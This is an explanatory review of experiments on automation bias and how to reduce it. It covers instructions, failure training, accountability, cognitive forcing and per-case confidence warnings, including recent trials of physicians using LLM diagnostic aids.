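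Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training made the cadets more discerning, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, which is close to guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have more reason to take advice. The two groups still differed in how often they followed wrong advice after adjusting for practice scores, but the surveys were three years apart, which may also have affected the results.

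### When the better evidence is in view

Relying on an imperfect aid without checking it is reasonable only if checking takes real effort, because an effortless check is worth making whenever it might reveal an error. The students in Skitka's study had gauges and a map they knew were accurate on the same screen as the aid, yet they followed 65% of the wrong directives while believing that about 18% of all directives were wrong. If a glance at the gauges would have revealed every error, skipping it made sense only if the effort of glancing outweighed 18% of the harm from a wrong response.

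Any attention the aided students saved by not glancing at the gauges did not noticeably improve their steering. A wrong response had almost no consequences for them, because no real aircraft was at risk, but the same was true for the unaided students, who watched the gauges closely. Looking was more valuable to the unaided students, since they had no other way to learn of an event, but they evidently did not find it too much trouble.

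This reasoning risks being circular, because almost any neglected check looks sensible if we assume that the person cared little enough about the outcome. To show that people skip checks because the effort outweighs the benefit, researchers would have to measure both independently of the behaviour they are trying to explain.

The defence is weakest for people who check and still follow the aid, as more than half of the misled students did in Manzey and colleagues' experiments. After checking, they saved little time by following the aid. They may have been saving attention instead, but they already had the decisive evidence open, and a few more seconds with it could have prevented the wrong repair.

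## What reduces the errors, and what that shows about the cause

Someone who never opens the evidence needs different help from someone who opens it and misreads it. Researchers have tried reminders, lessons, practice, accountability and redesigned software. Each remedy is also a test of an explanation, because it should work best if it addresses the real cause of the errors:

| If the errors come from | They should become rarer when people |
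|---|---|
| Inattention | get a reminder to check, or have a second person watching |
| Effort | can check more easily |
| Lost responsibility | have to answer for the result |
| Misjudged reliability | learn how often the aid fails |

Such tests are not conclusive. A remedy can work without removing the original cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. A remedy may also make people more accurate in general without making a wrong aid less harmful. Payment and feedback had this effect on Shaw and Nave's participants, who followed fewer wrong answers but also solved more puzzles without the aid. Most experiments on remedies have no unaided group, so they can show that a remedy reduces errors with a faulty aid, but not that it reduces the number beyond what people would make on their own.

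### Reminders, orders and a lesson

Skitka's simulator experiment with 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs, also tested three kinds of instruction. Some crews were told that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map. Others were told that they must check every directive. The rest were told the same and were also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared on the screen with each directive.

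None of this significantly changed the number of missed events. Only the instructions affected how many of the six wrong directives the crews followed:

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed | Share of the six |
|---|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| You must check, plus the lesson | 2.59 | 43% |

Showing the word "Verify" with the directives made no significant difference to how often students followed wrong ones. If they were following them because they forgot to check, a reminder at exactly the right moment should have helped. But the word appeared with right and wrong directives alike, so it didn't help students tell which ones to doubt, and they may soon have stopped noticing it.

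Adding a second person did not significantly reduce how often people missed events or followed wrong directives. Shared responsibility may have cancelled out the benefit of having another person watching.

The lesson and the order together cut the follow rate by 21 points compared with the usual instruction. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick describe the same pattern in the study's 2000 journal version. Skitka also reports that crews who had the lesson did significantly better than crews who only had the order, but the published figures support this less clearly. Scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of about two errors. If each group had 32 crews, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.72 errors runs from about −0.2 to 1.7. The order may have accounted for some of the reduction, and knowing about the errors may have added little.

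The effort of checking fits this result better than misjudged reliability, which is a poor explanation because students in Skitka's other simulator experiment already thought the aid less reliable than it was. When a directive appears, the student knows when to look and usually where, so a check takes one glance. To catch an event that the aid doesn't announce, the student has to keep watching everything while steering. Students can be taught to make the glance, but teaching doesn't free the attention they need for constant watching.

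Skitka does not report separate results for each instruction group on the aid's correct directives, so the students who had the lesson may have become better at recognising wrong directives or less willing to follow any directive.

### More checking without better choices

A general warning can change which information people look at without changing their decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers made the dashboard overrate two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrate one whose academic title it did not recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

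About a third of the participants read a warning that similar systems make errors and an instruction to check all the relevant information. For the first job, this group opened an average of 15.2 of the most detailed pages on applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second job, they spent 32 seconds reading the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the control group.

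The warning did not significantly improve people's choices. People who were warned picked an average of 4.39 suitable applicants out of five for each job, while the control group picked 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. The control group was already right more than 80% of the time, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

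Across all participants, those who opened more of the detailed pages made better choices (correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second). But careful people may both open more pages and judge applicants better, so these correlations don't show that extra checking would improve anyone's choices.

The warned participants also rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 against 3.72. The warning may have given them false confidence, but the higher rating may also reflect more checking. Two of the four questions behind the rating asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments without checking. People who had checked more would score higher on those two questions even if they felt no surer of their choices.

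### Practice with an aid that fails

People may learn more from seeing an aid fail than from being told that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, using an earlier version of Manzey and colleagues' life-support task. All the students were told that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. Half then trained with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had detected. The other half trained with an aid that caught all ten.

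In the test, the aid dealt correctly with nine faults in a row, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. After excluding one student who ignored the instructions, Bahner and colleagues found:

| Error | Students who had seen misses | Students who had only heard about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
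| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |

About three-quarters of the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups.

The 62-point gap at the first miss is large but imprecise, because it compares 2 students out of 11 with 8 out of 10. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 19 to 81 points. By the second miss, the gap had nearly disappeared. The other students seem to have learned about as much from a single failure during the test as their peers had from the practice. The practice is still useful, because an operator who first sees a miss in training may avoid an accident at work.

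Seeing the aid miss problems also had a drawback. While nothing was wrong and the aid was correctly silent, students who had seen misses requested readings 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for the others.

Practice with an aid that missed faults reduced omission errors but not commission errors, the reverse of what Skitka found for the lesson. The results are compatible because every diagnosis the aid gave in training had been correct, so students had no new reason to doubt its diagnoses. Both groups opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students who trained with an aid that gave wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm.

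The students became more careful only about the function that had failed, so people seem to learn separately how far they can rely on an aid's alarms and on its diagnoses. This supports the idea that people make these errors partly because they misjudge the aid's reliability. It also fits the checking rule, since someone who has seen an aid miss two of ten faults has more reason to watch for misses than someone who has seen it catch all ten.

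That doesn't explain why Skitka's lesson failed to reduce omissions, because the lesson covered both errors. Competing tasks may be the reason. Skitka's students had to steer constantly. Bahner and colleagues' students had to record a reading once a minute and click on an icon about as often, so they had more time to watch for faults. But the experiments also differed in whether students saw failures for themselves or learned about them in a lesson, which could also explain the result.

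Kupfer and colleagues suggest programming occasional errors into working systems and pointing them out to users who miss them. This would repeat the lesson during everyday use, but the system would have to correct each planted error before anyone acted on it. Judging by Bahner and colleagues' results, the planted errors would also have to include every kind of failure that users need to catch.

### Accountability

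Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors in Skitka's simulator. If that feeling causes the errors, holding people accountable should reduce them.

Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment in which Skitka and co-authors held some participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants checked the aid more and made better decisions. But accountability might also have improved decisions made without an aid, so the result is stronger evidence that accountability reduces errors than that a loss of responsibility causes them.

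Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that holding professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had also linked feeling accountable to less automation bias in two groups of people.

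The pilots' results could mean that accountability works only if people take it to heart, but there are other possible explanations. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checks. Professional pilots may also feel so responsible for their flying that an experimenter can add little. Mosier and colleagues found the link between feeling accountable and checking in an unplanned analysis, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups.

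Kupfer and colleagues also tested whether accountability would help. They told a third of their recruiters that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. These participants did not check significantly more than the control group or choose better applicants.

They did agree more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). But the question referred to responsibility under the data protection law, which the researchers had mentioned only to this group. They may have agreed more strongly because they remembered the instruction rather than because they felt more responsible.

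Experimenters may find it hard to change how accountable people feel. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, told 20 participants that they would be interviewed after a computer game and told another 20 that nobody was collecting data. The groups scored differently in the game but did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins found only two earlier studies of accountability in people working with automation, so there is little evidence on either side.

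Some radiologists in the study by Kim and colleagues feared legal trouble, which suggests that accountability can also encourage people to follow an aid. Whether accountability reduces errors probably depends on whether people expect more blame for following a wrong aid or for overruling a right one.

### Easier checks and deciding first

If people skip checks because of the effort, easier checks should reduce errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This is good evidence that effort matters, at least when people have an explanation to check. Effort may also explain why written explanations failed to protect lay people from wrong melanoma predictions, because deciding whether an irregular edge is a sign of cancer takes much the same skill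 as making the diagnosis.

Designers can instead make people think before they accept an answer, an approach called cognitive forcing. A program may hide its recommendation until the user has answered, or ask the user why the recommendation might be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in a 2021 experiment. According to *AI Watchdog*, making people commit to an answer first, or withholding information, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, also lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects.

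*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Users may switch off such a feature if they can.

Cognitive forcing also doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations. The designs were especially ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Making people enter an answer before they see the advice doesn't ensure that they have thought about it.

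Even a correct first answer protects people only partly, since one in five in Berger and colleagues' datasets gave theirs up after seeing wrong advice.

Deciding first can also reduce the benefit of good advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis first and 43 gave their own answers first. The second group's initial answers provided the baseline without AI:

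| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |

The AI alone scored about 90%. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Being strongly influenced by an AI this accurate mostly helps. The trial therefore shows a possible disadvantage of deciding first, but it can't show how much deciding first would protect physicians when the AI is wrong.

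Deciding before consulting the AI may give only partial protection. When physicians worked through cases themselves first, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

A physician who answers first can also influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI did. The physicians were supposed to enter their answers into the chat, so the AI probably adapted its list to match. A physician could mistake this agreement for an independent second opinion. The program could prevent this by recording the physician's answer but hiding it from the AI until the AI has given its own.

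### Warnings about particular cases

Skitka's "Verify" prompt appeared with every directive, but a more selective warning could direct people to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested this approach in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the study, 72 physicians trained to use AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

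One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw a notice giving ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests, and a number and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. According to the trial's registered plan, three language models gave each recommendation a confidence score, and the average score determined the colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant it was 100%. One of the three models was GPT-5.1 itself, so the warnings were not entirely independent.

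Physicians with the notice and warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of this gain came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, they scored about 15 points higher on those cases. The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they already include any loss from good advice that the warnings led physicians to reject, but they don't show how large that loss was.

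The warnings may have made physicians think harder, but they also gave them new information about each case. Suppose a physician copies every recommendation and would get half of the cases right alone. With three of six recommendations wrong, copying gives three right answers. If red lights mark exactly the three wrong ones, the physician can copy the others and work out the marked cases alone:

Without warnings: 3 / 6 = 50%

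With perfect warnings: (3 + 0.5 × 3) / 6 = 75%

This physician gains 25 points without getting better at judging the AI's reasoning. Real warnings would be less accurate, and many physicians would not copy everything. But the information alone could easily account for a gain of 7.6 points.

The accuracy notice probably contributed less than the warnings. ChatGPT's results on standard tests were a poor guide to the accuracy of these recommendations, half of which contained serious errors. Physicians who relied on the notice could have trusted the recommendations too much. The trial tested the notice and warnings together, so it can't separate their effects.

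The warnings might also work less well outside the trial. Language models may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted into an otherwise sound recommendation, but GPT-5.1 may be confident in its own mistakes, and other models may make the same ones. A green light beside a wrong diagnosis could then mislead physicians more than the diagnosis alone, because people may also follow the warning system without checking.

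Researchers could test how much the lights' information matters by giving another group the same coloured lights, shuffled at random among the cases. If those physicians also caught more errors, the lights would be helping by making them more careful. If only the accurate lights helped, most of the benefit would come from a second aid that was often right when the first was wrong.
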